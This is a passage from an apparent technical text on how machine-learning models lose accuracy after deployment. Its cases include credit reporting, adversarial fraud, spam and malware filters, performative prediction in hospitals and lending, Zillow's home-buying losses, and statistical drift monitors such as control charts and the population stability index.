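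Fifteen months after reporting resumed, FICO divided the borrowers with a payment due into four groups.

| Student loan record by April 2026 | Borrowers | Average change in score over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquent in the past 6 months | 3.2 million | −38 |
| Delinquent 6 to 18 months ago, since changed status | 4.9 million | +16 |
| No delinquency, no recent payment | 0.7 million | +5 |
| No delinquency, at least one recent payment | 12.0 million | +6 |

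The average score for the whole population fell only one point that year, from 715 to 714, so a lender watching the average would have seen almost no change. The returning information was useful. Among people with a student loan delinquency in the past year, 30.4% of those with credit cards were also behind on a card, and 20.2% of those with car loans were behind on one, well above the rates for other borrowers. Some had probably been in difficulty long before 2025, while their credit files looked clean.

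By the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student loan balances were at least 90 days late (Farrington, 2026, *New York Fed: Student Loan Delinquency Rises To 10.9%*). The rate at which loans newly became that late had fallen from 14.26% to 7.72%. The total can rise even as this rate falls, because a late loan stays in the total until the borrower catches up or the loan leaves the books. Across all household debt, 5% was in some form of trouble, which *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) describes as consistent with conditions before the pandemic.

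Reporting rules can also make borrowers look worse. Under a new FHA policy, borrowers who fall behind must complete a three-month trial payment plan before their loan changes from "delinquent" to "current". FICO suggests this may partly explain a jump in recorded mortgage delinquency in January 2026 and the drop in April. A model fitted to the January records would count some people as delinquent while they were making every payment their plan required.

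## Fraud, spam and abuse filters whose opponents adapt

Fraudsters and spammers try to mislead the models that stop them, unlike the lawmakers who protected borrowers in 2020, who misled credit models unintentionally. When a filter blocks one kind of fraud, the people behind it lose income until they find a kind that passes, and then they repeat it. Because they abandon whatever fails, the shift they cause ends up among the cases the model misses, whereas an accidental shift may affect cases the model still handles well.

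*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how fraudsters adapt to filters, based on experience at the travel site Booking.com. Fraudsters gradually shift toward the attacks that succeed, and occasionally retry an old attack to see if the filter still catches it. Honest customers also change their behavior, for example with the seasons, but largely independently of what the filter blocks. *Trident* (2026) reports that developers of malware (harmful software) often submit early versions to public detection tools, possibly to test them before use.

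### A game between a filter and a spammer

The first spam filters that learned from examples worked well until spammers began to disguise their messages. Engineers updated the filters, and spammers found new disguises. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a mathematical game and argued that existing methods for concept drift did not cover it, because those methods allowed the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

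Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature xᵢ of a message:

score(x) = ln[P(spam)/P(innocent)] + Σ ln[P(xᵢ|spam)/P(xᵢ|innocent)].

It blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold T. The spammer looks for the cheapest altered message x′ that gets through:

minimise W(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≤ T,

where W is the total cost of the changes. The spammer makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not change an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

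Suppose a delivered message is worth 3 units to a spammer, who can make three changes to it. The first lowers its score by 2.5 and costs 4 units, the second lowers it by 1.2 and costs 1, and the third lowers it by 1 and costs 1. If the message scores 2 above the threshold, the spammer makes the second and third changes, which are enough together and cost 2 units. If it scores 4 above the threshold, it needs all three changes, which cost 6 units, so the spammer doesn't disguise it.

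The filter's designers can then work out which messages the spammer would disguise and adjust the filter accordingly. In spam experiments, Dalvi and colleagues found that this approach could greatly outperform an ordinary filter. But they assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's formula, which they concede is unlikely in practice. Their method also needs a list of possible changes, so it offers less protection against disguises missing from that list.

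The game also suggests that text generators could make more spam worth sending. If software that rewrites messages automatically cut all the costs in the example by two-thirds, disguising the second message would cost 2 instead of 6, and it would become worth sending. Generated voices and images could similarly weaken checks that rely on a person's voice or face being hard to imitate. The game predicts the direction of these effects but not their size.

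When people adopt an innocent word in place of an insult, an abuse filter fitted to older posts will still score the word as harmless. This is concept drift. Moderators who rely on user reports may learn of the new meaning late, since many readers who understand the code may approve of it. Cardholders, by contrast, have a financial reason to report payment fraud.

### Why the alerts can look normal

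An invented example shows how new fraud can escape notice. A payment company handles 500 frauds a month. Its filter flags 500 transactions, of which 400 are fraudulent, so its precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity) are both 400/500 = 80%. Opponents then either add 200 frauds of a kind the filter does not recognise, or convert 200 of the existing 500 to that kind.

| | Before | 200 frauds added | 200 frauds converted |
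|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| Transactions flagged | 500 | 500 | 340 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 400 | 240 |
| Missed frauds | 100 | 300 | 260 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Recall | 80% | 57% | 48% |

If opponents add frauds that the filter misses, staff who check every flag still find 400 frauds and 100 false alarms, and their checks don't show that missed frauds have tripled. If opponents instead convert frauds the filter would have caught into ones it misses, the number of flags falls by about a third, and a manager might conclude that fraud has declined.

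### Late labels and missing labels

The company learns of missed frauds mainly through chargebacks, which occur when a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the seller. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a real system took to block a card after its first fraud. The system blocked only 1% of the cards within an hour and 30% within a day, but it blocked a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had another transaction within a day of the first fraud.

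Collecting nearly all the labels takes longer. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains that the payment company Stripe left a 60-day gap between its newest training data and the present to allow time for disputes to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly observe transactions for 120 days or more when evaluating fraud models.

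When a company blocks a transaction, it usually never learns whether the transaction was fraudulent. The purchase does not go through, so no cardholder can dispute it, and an honest customer may simply shop elsewhere. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes these missing labels from ordinary label delay. If the delay is unrelated to the model or the outcome, accuracy estimates are merely out of date. But if the model's decisions determine which labels appear, the estimates are biased, and waiting longer will not correct them.

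The missing labels also affect the next model. Manapat describes how Stripe retrained its fraud model a year after the original, with the same features and algorithm, and got much worse results. The original model had been blocking fraud for a year, so the fraud in the new data was mostly what it had missed. Manapat says that fraudsters do adapt, but that this did not explain so large a drop.

In the example above, the filter blocks 400 of the original 500 frauds, so only the other 100 get a label. A new model fitted to those 100 would have few examples of the kinds of fraud that the old filter blocked. If it replaced the old filter, it might let through the most familiar kinds of fraud.

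Insurers can create the same bias when they choose which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who concentrate on the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with chances proportional to their estimated probability of fraud. If three claims have estimates of 60%, 30% and 10% and the insurer can investigate one, it would pick the 10% claim a tenth of the time instead of never.

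### Letting some suspect payments through

A payment company can recover some of the missing labels by approving a random share of the transactions it would otherwise block. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures for a million transactions. The model scores 100,000 of them above its blocking threshold, and the company lets 5% of these through. Of those 5,000, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the precision is 80%. Each one stands for 20 transactions, which gives an estimate of 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold and went through anyway. The estimated recall is therefore

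80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 89%.

When the company trains the next model, it weights each of these 5,000 transactions by 20, so that the data resemble what it would have seen if it had blocked nothing.

A uniform 5% spends too much on transactions that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends a probability p that falls as the score rises, with many transactions let through just above the threshold and very few at the top. Each transaction then gets a weight of 1/p, and the estimated number of frauds is

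Σ yᵢ/pᵢ,

summed over all the transactions the company allowed, where yᵢ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. A single fraud with p = 0.001 counts as 1,000, so a few chance results at high scores can change the estimate considerably.

Smaller companies also get less reliable estimates. If the company in the earlier example lets through 5% of its 500 flagged transactions, it gets 25 labels a month. If the filter's true precision is 80%, its measured precision could easily fall anywhere between 64% and 96% by chance. With Manapat's 5,000 labels, the range would be about 79% to 81%. The small company could combine several months of results, but its opponents may change their methods in the meantime.

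The filter already lets the 200 new frauds through, so the company learns of them from cardholder disputes, not from random pass-through. If it waits 60 days for disputes, then about two months after the change it can combine an estimated 400 frauds among the flagged transactions with 300 among the others and calculate a recall of 57%. Frauds that nobody reports would still be missing, so the true recall could be lower.

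Tax and colleagues describe a control group of transactions that a company always approves. The group provides unbiased labels, but it is costly because the company must knowingly let some fraud succeed. Manapat suggests setting a budget for the loss, such as $10,000 a month.

### Time-ordered tests of malware classifiers

Researchers can measure long-term decay more easily for malware than for payments, because large public collections contain dated apps and the verdicts of many antivirus programs. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They tested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

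F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

When the training and test apps were a random mix from all three years, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split puts relatives of many test apps into the training data. In real use, a classifier also has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained.

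Most of the errors in the time-ordered test were missed malware. Over the two years, DREBIN's precision averaged 0.75 and its recall 0.48. MaMaDroid's precision was 0.77, but its recall was only 0.20. As in the fraud example, someone who looked only at the alerts would have found about three-quarters of them correct and might not have suspected how much malware was getting through.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for such tests. All training apps must be older than the test apps, malware and harmless apps must come from the same period, and the test data must contain a realistic share of malware. The last rule matters because, with too much malware in the test data, a program that can't tell malware from harmless apps can still score well. When the researchers raised the share of malware to 90% in both training and test data, the F1 scores in the time-ordered tests were 0.94 and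 0.96. A program that labels every app as malware would score 0.95 on the same data, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1.

To summarise decay in one number, they average the score P over N months:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ [P(k) + P(k+1)]/2.

*DRMD* (2025), a newer malware detection method, uses the same rules and the same measure.

The next table gives this average F1 score for several ways of slowing the decay. In the rows with a percentage, experts label that share of each month's new apps, the ones the classifier is least certain about, and the classifier learns from the labels. Rejection quarantines apps with uncertain classifications until someone inspects them.

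| Method | Apps labelled | Apps quarantined (DREBIN / MaMaDroid) | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Rejection | 0 | 10,283 / 3,595 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Label 1% | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label 5% | 3,589 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Label 10% | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling a well-chosen 5% of the apps gave DREBIN most of the benefit of labelling all of them. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, so the 5% would take about 45 days and the full set 900. Rejection helped DREBIN as much as labelling 1% of the apps, but left about one app in seven for staff to inspect. It made MaMaDroid's score worse, perhaps because MaMaDroid assigned high confidence to many of its wrong classifications. Even with every app labelled, neither classifier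 returned to its score from the random split.

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from later years. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) for a boosted-tree model without updates and for two adaptive methods that received 400 new labels a month. All three used features that can be read from an app without running it.

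| Year of test apps | No updates | Chen and colleagues' method | CADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6 | 95.9 | 92.4 |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3 | 87.0 | 52.2 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7 | 70.5 | 20.6 |

Methods given the same supply of labels produced very different results, so how a method chooses and uses labels matters, as well as how many it gets. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) also found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

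Opponents caused only part of the change. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more than malware since 2013, probably because Android and the tools for building apps had changed. A drop in accuracy in an adversarial field therefore does not prove that opponents have found a weakness. The scores also varied widely from year to year. Few companies would leave a classifier from 2013 unchanged for 12 years. The test shows how far accuracy can fall without maintenance, but it exaggerates the decay of a regularly updated filter.

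### A burst of fraud that outran retraining

Payment fraud can change within days. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested several filters on nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, where Ma works and Tan was an intern. The data contained 813 confirmed frauds and a sample of legitimate payments. Most weeks had between 38 and 103 frauds, but the eighth had 235, including 206 from one coordinated attack.

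The test simulated label delay by training each week's filter only on outcomes at least two weeks old. Labels from the eighth week therefore could not have reached a filter until the tenth week, after the test had ended. The filter could not have learned about this attack in time, however often the company retrained it.

Tan and colleagues compared boosted decision trees with a large language model that read each payment alongside the customer's recent history. The full version of the language model system included a second program that proposed new blocking rules each week and kept those that past outcomes supported. The researchers report recall relative to boosted trees that were never retrained, so the table gives the difference in percentage points.

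| Filter | All 813 frauds | The 206 frauds in the burst | 55 high-value frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, retrained periodically | +4.1 | +9.2 | −3.7 |
| Language model, no updates | +5.0 | +38.4 | −16.4 |
| Language model with weekly rules | +12.3 | +41.7 | +10.9 |

The language model could catch the attack without labelled examples of it, because it could compare a payment with what the customer usually did. But without the weekly rules, it missed more high-value fraud than the old trees did. It also took more than a second per payment, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the trees, and blocked about 6% of payments instead of 5%. The strongest result comes from a single attack at one company, so it is promising but not conclusive.

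Updates can also make a filter too aggressive. In another version, the language model kept written notes on its past mistakes without checking them against outcomes. Its recall rose, but it blocked between 15% and 41% of payments, depending on the language model used.

Flagging every unusual payment is a simpler way to catch new attacks, but Tax and colleagues warn that it would cause a spike of false alarms each time the website changes, because honest customers then look unusual too. They describe a more targeted stopgap: investigators write a rule for a new attack by hand and use it until the model has learned to recognise the attack. Fraudsters can make such a rule useless soon after it takes effect.

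### The limits of human review

Companies often approve payments with low fraud scores, block those with high scores and send the rest to staff. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) examined when a company has enough evidence to let the model decide the low- and high-scoring payments. He proved that past labels cannot guarantee anything about the current error rate unless the company assumes some limit on how fast fraud changes. Without such a limit, the company's observations are consistent with all of its latest approved payments being honest, and also with all of them being fraudulent.

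Deng's method therefore relies on random audits and adds an allowance for their age. The company automates a range of scores only if

upper estimate of audited error + L · average age of audits ≤ permitted error,

where L is the fastest increase in the error rate that the company considers plausible. For example, suppose it permits 1% fraud among approved payments, its audits support an upper estimate of 0.6%, and L is 0.1 percentage points a week. Audits that are three weeks old give 0.9%, so the company can approve these payments automatically. Audits that are eight weeks old give 1.4%, so the payments go to staff.

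More frequent audits provide fresher evidence, but they take up staff time that automation is meant to save. Deng simulated audits on three public datasets of financial crime. The method automated 84%, 67% and 81% of cases, while staff still had to review 24%, 46% and 43%. Each pair exceeds 100% because staff also audited some of the automated cases. These results assume that L is zero, meaning the risk did not rise after the audits. If opponents are adapting, a company would have to set L higher, and the method could leave more cases to staff.

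## When the model's own use changes the data

When a fraud filter blocks a payment, no one sees whether the payment would have turned out to be fraudulent. With a hospital model, outcomes are still visible, but the model's alerts change them because doctors try to prevent what it predicts.

The more often treatment prevents the outcome a model predicts, the less accurate the model appears. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, all of whom would develop kidney failure without treatment. Doctors treat them and prevent 60 of the failures. All 100 alerts were correct, but the record shows 40 correct alerts and 60 apparently false ones, a positive predictive value of 40%. A much worse model that flagged 40 patients heading for kidney failure and 60 healthy ones would produce the same record if treatment had no effect.

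If the hospital retrains the model on this record, the data will show 100 patients with the same warning signs, 40 of whom had kidney failure, so the model will estimate a 40% risk for the next such patient. If the alert threshold is 50%, that patient gets no alert and perhaps no treatment, although the risk without treatment is still 100%. If treatment had prevented 95 failures, the new estimate would be 5%, and the patients who benefited most would have the lowest estimated risk. Here treatment changes the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, whereas Epic's first sepsis model used treatment as an input.

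A hospital's first model can have the same flaw, because doctors were treating patients before any model existed. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data behind most clinical prediction models include some patients who had already received the treatment the model is supposed to guide. Such a model estimates risk under past care, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment.

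### Performative prediction

Feedback can also make a prediction come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, and the record then seems to confirm the prediction. The paper calls predictions performative when acting on them changes the outcome.

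In the standard theory, cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters θ, such as the weights in a regression. The model's average error in use is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a case with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases that developers use to judge them.

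When developers retrain, they choose the parameters that fit the data produced under the previous model:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ(t)).

A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged. For example, suppose the default rate in one group of borrowers is

default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted rate,

because the bank sets its interest rates by the prediction. If the bank starts by predicting 6%, the actual rate is 8.4%. It retrains and predicts 8.4%, and the rate rises to 9.4%. Further retraining brings the prediction to 10%, where it stays, because 6% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%.

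At that point the model is perfectly calibrated, but the bank's own interest rates account for 4 of the 10 percentage points in the default rate. A model that predicted 0% for everyone would have a lower average squared error than the stable model, 0.06 instead of 0.09, because the bank would charge low interest rates and defaults would stay at 6%.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable point if

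ε < γ/β.

The constant ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters. The loss has a curvature of at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so each round removes 60% of the remaining distance. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

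The hospital with the 50% threshold fails the condition on ε, because a tiny drop in the estimate, from just above 50% to just below, raises the rate of kidney failure from 40% to 100%. It also has no stable point. The model first estimates 100%, so doctors treat the patients and 40% have kidney failure. After retraining, the model estimates 40%, so nobody gets an alert and all the patients have kidney failure. The next retraining brings the estimate back to 100%, and the cycle repeats.

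Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If the hospital gave all its past rounds equal weight, its estimate would settle near 50% but keep crossing the threshold, and the patients would get no alert in about one round in six.

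Under recent theory, such alternation counts as a kind of stability. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a mixture of models can be stable even if no single model is. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a method that finds stable mixtures with exponentially fewer deployments and does not require the data to change smoothly with the model. For the hospital, one such mixture would issue alerts at random five times out of six and leave the other patients untreated. Stability is therefore a poor goal when the purpose of a prediction is to prevent the outcome.

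The theory also assumes that D(θ) itself never changes, so the same model always produces the same data. A pandemic or a new drug would break that assumption.

### Simulated intensive care

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this feedback with the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death and acute kidney injury within five days of admission. They varied how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked, then altered the outcomes accordingly. They measured specificity at the threshold that caught 90% of cases.

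| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use a model for death, then retrain it once | It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Use a model for kidney injury, then build a new one for death | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Use both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients on a ward die, a model with an original specificity of 80% gives 180 false alerts among the 900 survivors. If it loses between 9% and 39% of that specificity, the false alerts rise to between 245 and 461, while it still catches 90 of the deaths. A likely reason for the loss is that treatment saved some very ill patients, so the retrained model gives lower scores to patients like them. Catching 90% of deaths then requires a lower threshold, which more of the healthier patients exceed.

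In the second scenario, the model that predicts death has never been used, but its training data come from a hospital that used another model to predict kidney injury. When doctors prevent a kidney injury, they may also prevent a death that would have followed from it. The new model's developers may not know that an older model influenced the records.

The third scenario requires no retraining. Suppose both models score a patient at eight o'clock, and doctors respond to the kidney alert at nine. The eight o'clock estimate of the patient's risk of death is then out of date. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that the second model would need new measurements, which can be costly or impractical to collect.

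The ranges are wide partly because they depend on the team's assumptions about treatment and compliance. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know either in advance. The upper figures may therefore be unrealistic for a ward where doctors ignore most alerts or can do little to prevent deaths. The first scenario covers only one retraining, so it can't show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse. The team simulated only yes-or-no predictions from tabular intensive care data, though Vaid told the university that the findings apply equally outside health care.

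Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They recommend that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions affected. With such a record, the hospital in the kidney example could at least see that all 60 apparent false alarms had led to treatment. To work out how many of those 60 patients would have had kidney failure without treatment, it would still need data on untreated patients or a sound estimate of the treatment's effect.

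### Zillow Offers, where an estimate became a bid

A company can also change its own data by trading on a prediction. Zillow, the largest US property website, publishes an estimate of each home's value, called the Zestimate. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from owners, made repairs and resold them. At first, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate before Zillow made an offer. From February 2021, Zillow used the Zestimate itself as its initial offer in some markets.

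Suppose a home is worth $400,000, and the model is equally likely to estimate $20,000 too high or too low. Its average error is zero. But an owner who knows the home's value will reject an offer of $380,000 and accept one of $420,000. If Zillow offers the model's estimate to 1,000 such owners, it buys about 500 homes and overpays by $20,000 for each, or $10 million in total.

Economists call this adverse selection. It is weaker if some owners don't know what their homes are worth. If half of all owners accept any bid, Zillow buys 750 homes and overpays by an average of about $6,700. Owners may also accept a low bid for the convenience of a quick sale. An owner who values that convenience at $25,000 would accept the $380,000 bid.

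A test of the model on all homes would not reveal the problem. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 reports that the Zestimate had a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes, or about $10,600 and $29,000 on a $400,000 home. These figures don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, and they don't separate the owners who would accept a bid from those who would refuse it.

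In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Fourth-quarter losses on the homes were lower than expected, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Group Reports Fourth Quarter & Full Year Results*, but The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022) put the loss for the year at more than $880 million.

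### Explanations for Zillow's losses

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Zillow had to predict, months ahead, what a home would sell for after repairs. If it expected a $400,000 home to gain 1.5% a month for four months and the home gained 0.5% a month, the forecast would be about $16,500 too high. In June 2021, Zillow changed the Zestimate to react faster to the market. As with the toilet paper forecasts, a faster reaction helps during a surge but can raise a forecast just before the surge ends. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data company Zonda, said COVID had broken economists' models.

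Adverse selection makes Barton's explanation more plausible, because unpredictability can cause losses even if the forecasts are right on average. In the earlier example, if the typical error doubled to $40,000, the average overpayment caused by informed owners choosing which bids to accept would also double.

Investors who sued Zillow blame deliberate decisions instead. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out their claims. They allege that Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024 but was missing its targets, and had concluded that it was underestimating how fast prices were rising. So from about June to August 2021, under "Project Ketchup", it offered an average of 4% to 8% more than the algorithm and the pricing analysts recommended. The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022)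 adds that employees repeatedly warned that Zillow was paying too much.

Adding 6% to the bids in the example would raise them from $380,000 and $420,000 to $402,800 and $445,200. Informed owners would now accept both. Zillow would buy twice as many homes and overpay by an average of $24,000, so its total loss would rise from $10 million to $24 million.

The claimed increases of 4% to 8% are large compared with Zillow's write-down, which comes to about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. The homes it sold went for about $387,000 on average, so the increases would be $15,000 to $31,000 per home, or between half and nearly all of the write-down. But some of the increase may have corrected estimates that were too low, and Zillow bought some of the homes after August.

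A shortage of workers to renovate homes is a weaker explanation for the write-down. Zillow Group said limited capacity for renovation and resale was the main reason its home sales brought in $1.2 billion that quarter instead of the expected $1.45 billion. Delays add interest and upkeep costs and force the company to forecast prices further ahead, but they don't explain why Zillow paid more for homes than it expected to get back. The investors also claim that Zillow caused much of the backlog itself by asking contractors to renovate more homes for less money until they refused jobs.

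The most direct test would compare the algorithm's price for each home, before any increase, with what the home eventually sold for. If those prices were about right, the model was not the main cause of the losses. No court has ruled on the investors' claims. In 2022 the judge let most of the case proceed, but at that stage a court must treat the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld the investors' right to sue as a group. Zillow's request for Supreme Court review was still pending in July 2026.

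## Detecting a failing model before the outcomes are known

Zillow, like many lenders and hospitals, had to wait months to learn whether its predictions were right. A drift monitor can give an earlier warning, but its reliability depends on the data it uses. Comparing predictions with labels, the actual outcomes, measures the model's errors directly, but labels arrive late. A monitor can track the model's inputs and outputs immediately, but changes in them indicate a loss of accuracy only under assumptions that the operator has to justify.

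### Counting errors as labels arrive

The most direct monitor counts the model's mistakes. Suppose a model used to misclassify 10% of cases, and its operator wants to know whether the error rate has risen to 13%. Comparing two periods takes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labelled cases in each period, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Here

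n = 7.85 × (0.090 + 0.113) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770.

Confirming a rise to 20% would take about 200 cases in each period, but confirming a rise to 11.5% would take about 6,700. If a rise took 1,770 cases to confirm, a lender that makes 500 loans a month and follows each for a year would need three and a half months to make the loans and another 12 months to learn the last outcomes. It could therefore confirm the rise about 15 months after it began.

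Factories have long used control charts to watch for defects, and a model's operator can use them in the same way. The operator plots the error rate each week and investigates when it exceeds

p₀ + 3 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the normal error rate and n is the number of labels that week. With a normal rate of 10% and 500 labels a week, the limit is 14.0%. If the true rate rises to 13%, each week has slightly less than a one in four chance of exceeding the limit, so an alarm takes about four weeks on average, plus the label delay. Replacing the 3 with a 2 lowers the limit to 12.7% and raises the weekly chance of detection to more than half. But false alarms then occur about once every 40 weeks instead of once in ten years or so.

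Repeated checks need some such allowance for chance. If an operator runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every week on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A sequential test avoids this by using bounds that hold for all weeks together. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe one that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. It computes an upper bound U on the model's error before launch and a lower bound L(t) on its average error since then, and raises an alarm when

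L(t) > U + the rise the operator will tolerate.

A simple choice for U is the measured error plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of cases labelled before launch and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 1,000 cases and a δ of 5%, this adds 3.9 percentage points. A model with a measured error of 10% has an upper bound of 13.9%, so a lasting rise to 13% would probably never trigger an alarm, however many labels arrived later. With 10,000 cases, the margin would shrink to 1.2 points.

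### Comparing inputs with a reference period

Banks often monitor their credit models with the population stability index (PSI), which needs no labels. The bank divides an input or the score into bins and compares the expected share of cases in each bin, e, with the current share, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e).

The expected shares come from the data used to build the model. In the following example, each of four bins originally held a quarter of the borrowers.

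| Bin | Expected share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. A value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean that the bank has to rebuild the model. A value of 0.23 therefore calls for investigation, but it would count as a significant change under *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI that sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

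Potgieter and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary because they don't depend on the sample size. If the population has not changed, the average PSI is about the number of bins minus one, divided by the sample size. With ten bins and 50 borrowers, that is about 9/50 = 0.18. In the team's simulations, 24% of such samples reached 0.25 by chance.

They also simulated a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.1. With 500 borrowers, the measured index almost never reached 0.25. They consider this a failure to detect the shift, but a precise measurement of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. Whether it is a failure depends on whether a shift of this size harms the model, which the index does not measure.

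In their alternative, the bank first decides how far any bin's share may move, for example five percentage points. The sample size and the number of bins then determine the alarm threshold.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the PSI becomes infinite when a category appears in one population but not the other. Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula leaves out bins that are now empty, which can hide a large change. If one of the four bins empties and its borrowers spread evenly over the other three, this version gives a PSI of 0.07. By Lewis's thresholds, the bank would need to do nothing, although a quarter of its borrowers had changed bins.

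The PSI also doesn't show the direction of a shift. Suppose default rates in the four bins are 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, so the original population's overall rate is 5%. The shift in the table raises that rate to 6%. If the current shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% instead, the PSI would still be 0.23, but the overall rate would fall to 4%.

Two-sample tests instead estimate how often a difference this large would arise by chance if both sets of cases came from the same population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the table, that gap is 20 points, because 50% of borrowers used to be in the first two bins and 30% are now. An operator who tests 40 inputs separately has to allow for 40 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% significance level by 40, so flagging any one input requires much stronger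 evidence.

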